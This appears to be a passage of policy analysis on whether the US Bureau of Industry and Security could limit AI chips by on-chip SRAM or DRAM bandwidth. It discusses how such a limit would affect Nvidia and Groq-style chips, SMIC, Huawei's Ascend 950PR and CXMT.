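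BIS could add on-chip memory to its limits, but a limit based on bandwidth alone would also cover ordinary processors. A 64-core server processor can read about 25 terabytes per second from the small caches inside its cores. But those caches hold only a few megabytes, so a better test would measure how fast a chip can read 100 megabytes or more of on-chip memory. Ordinary processors can have large shared caches, but these are much slower than Groq's SRAM. BIS could check the proposed threshold against existing products before publishing it.

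Nvidia would lose some possible sales under such a limit, and the usual argument about scarce HBM would not apply to those sales. The limit also would not prevent Chinese companies from designing similar chips. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking in the newest processes, so SMIC is at less of a disadvantage in SRAM than in arithmetic, and these chips don't need the HBM that limits Huawei's output. They do need a lot of silicon, so controls on chipmaking equipment matter more than a limit on imports.

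Chips with cheaper DRAM are harder still to control. Huawei already uses such memory in the Ascend 950PR, and phones and personal computers contain similar DRAM. Banning it would disrupt a huge amount of ordinary trade and send more customers to CXMT. Limiting the total bandwidth of a finished AI chip remains practical, since BIS's January definition already counts cheaper DRAM as well as HBM.
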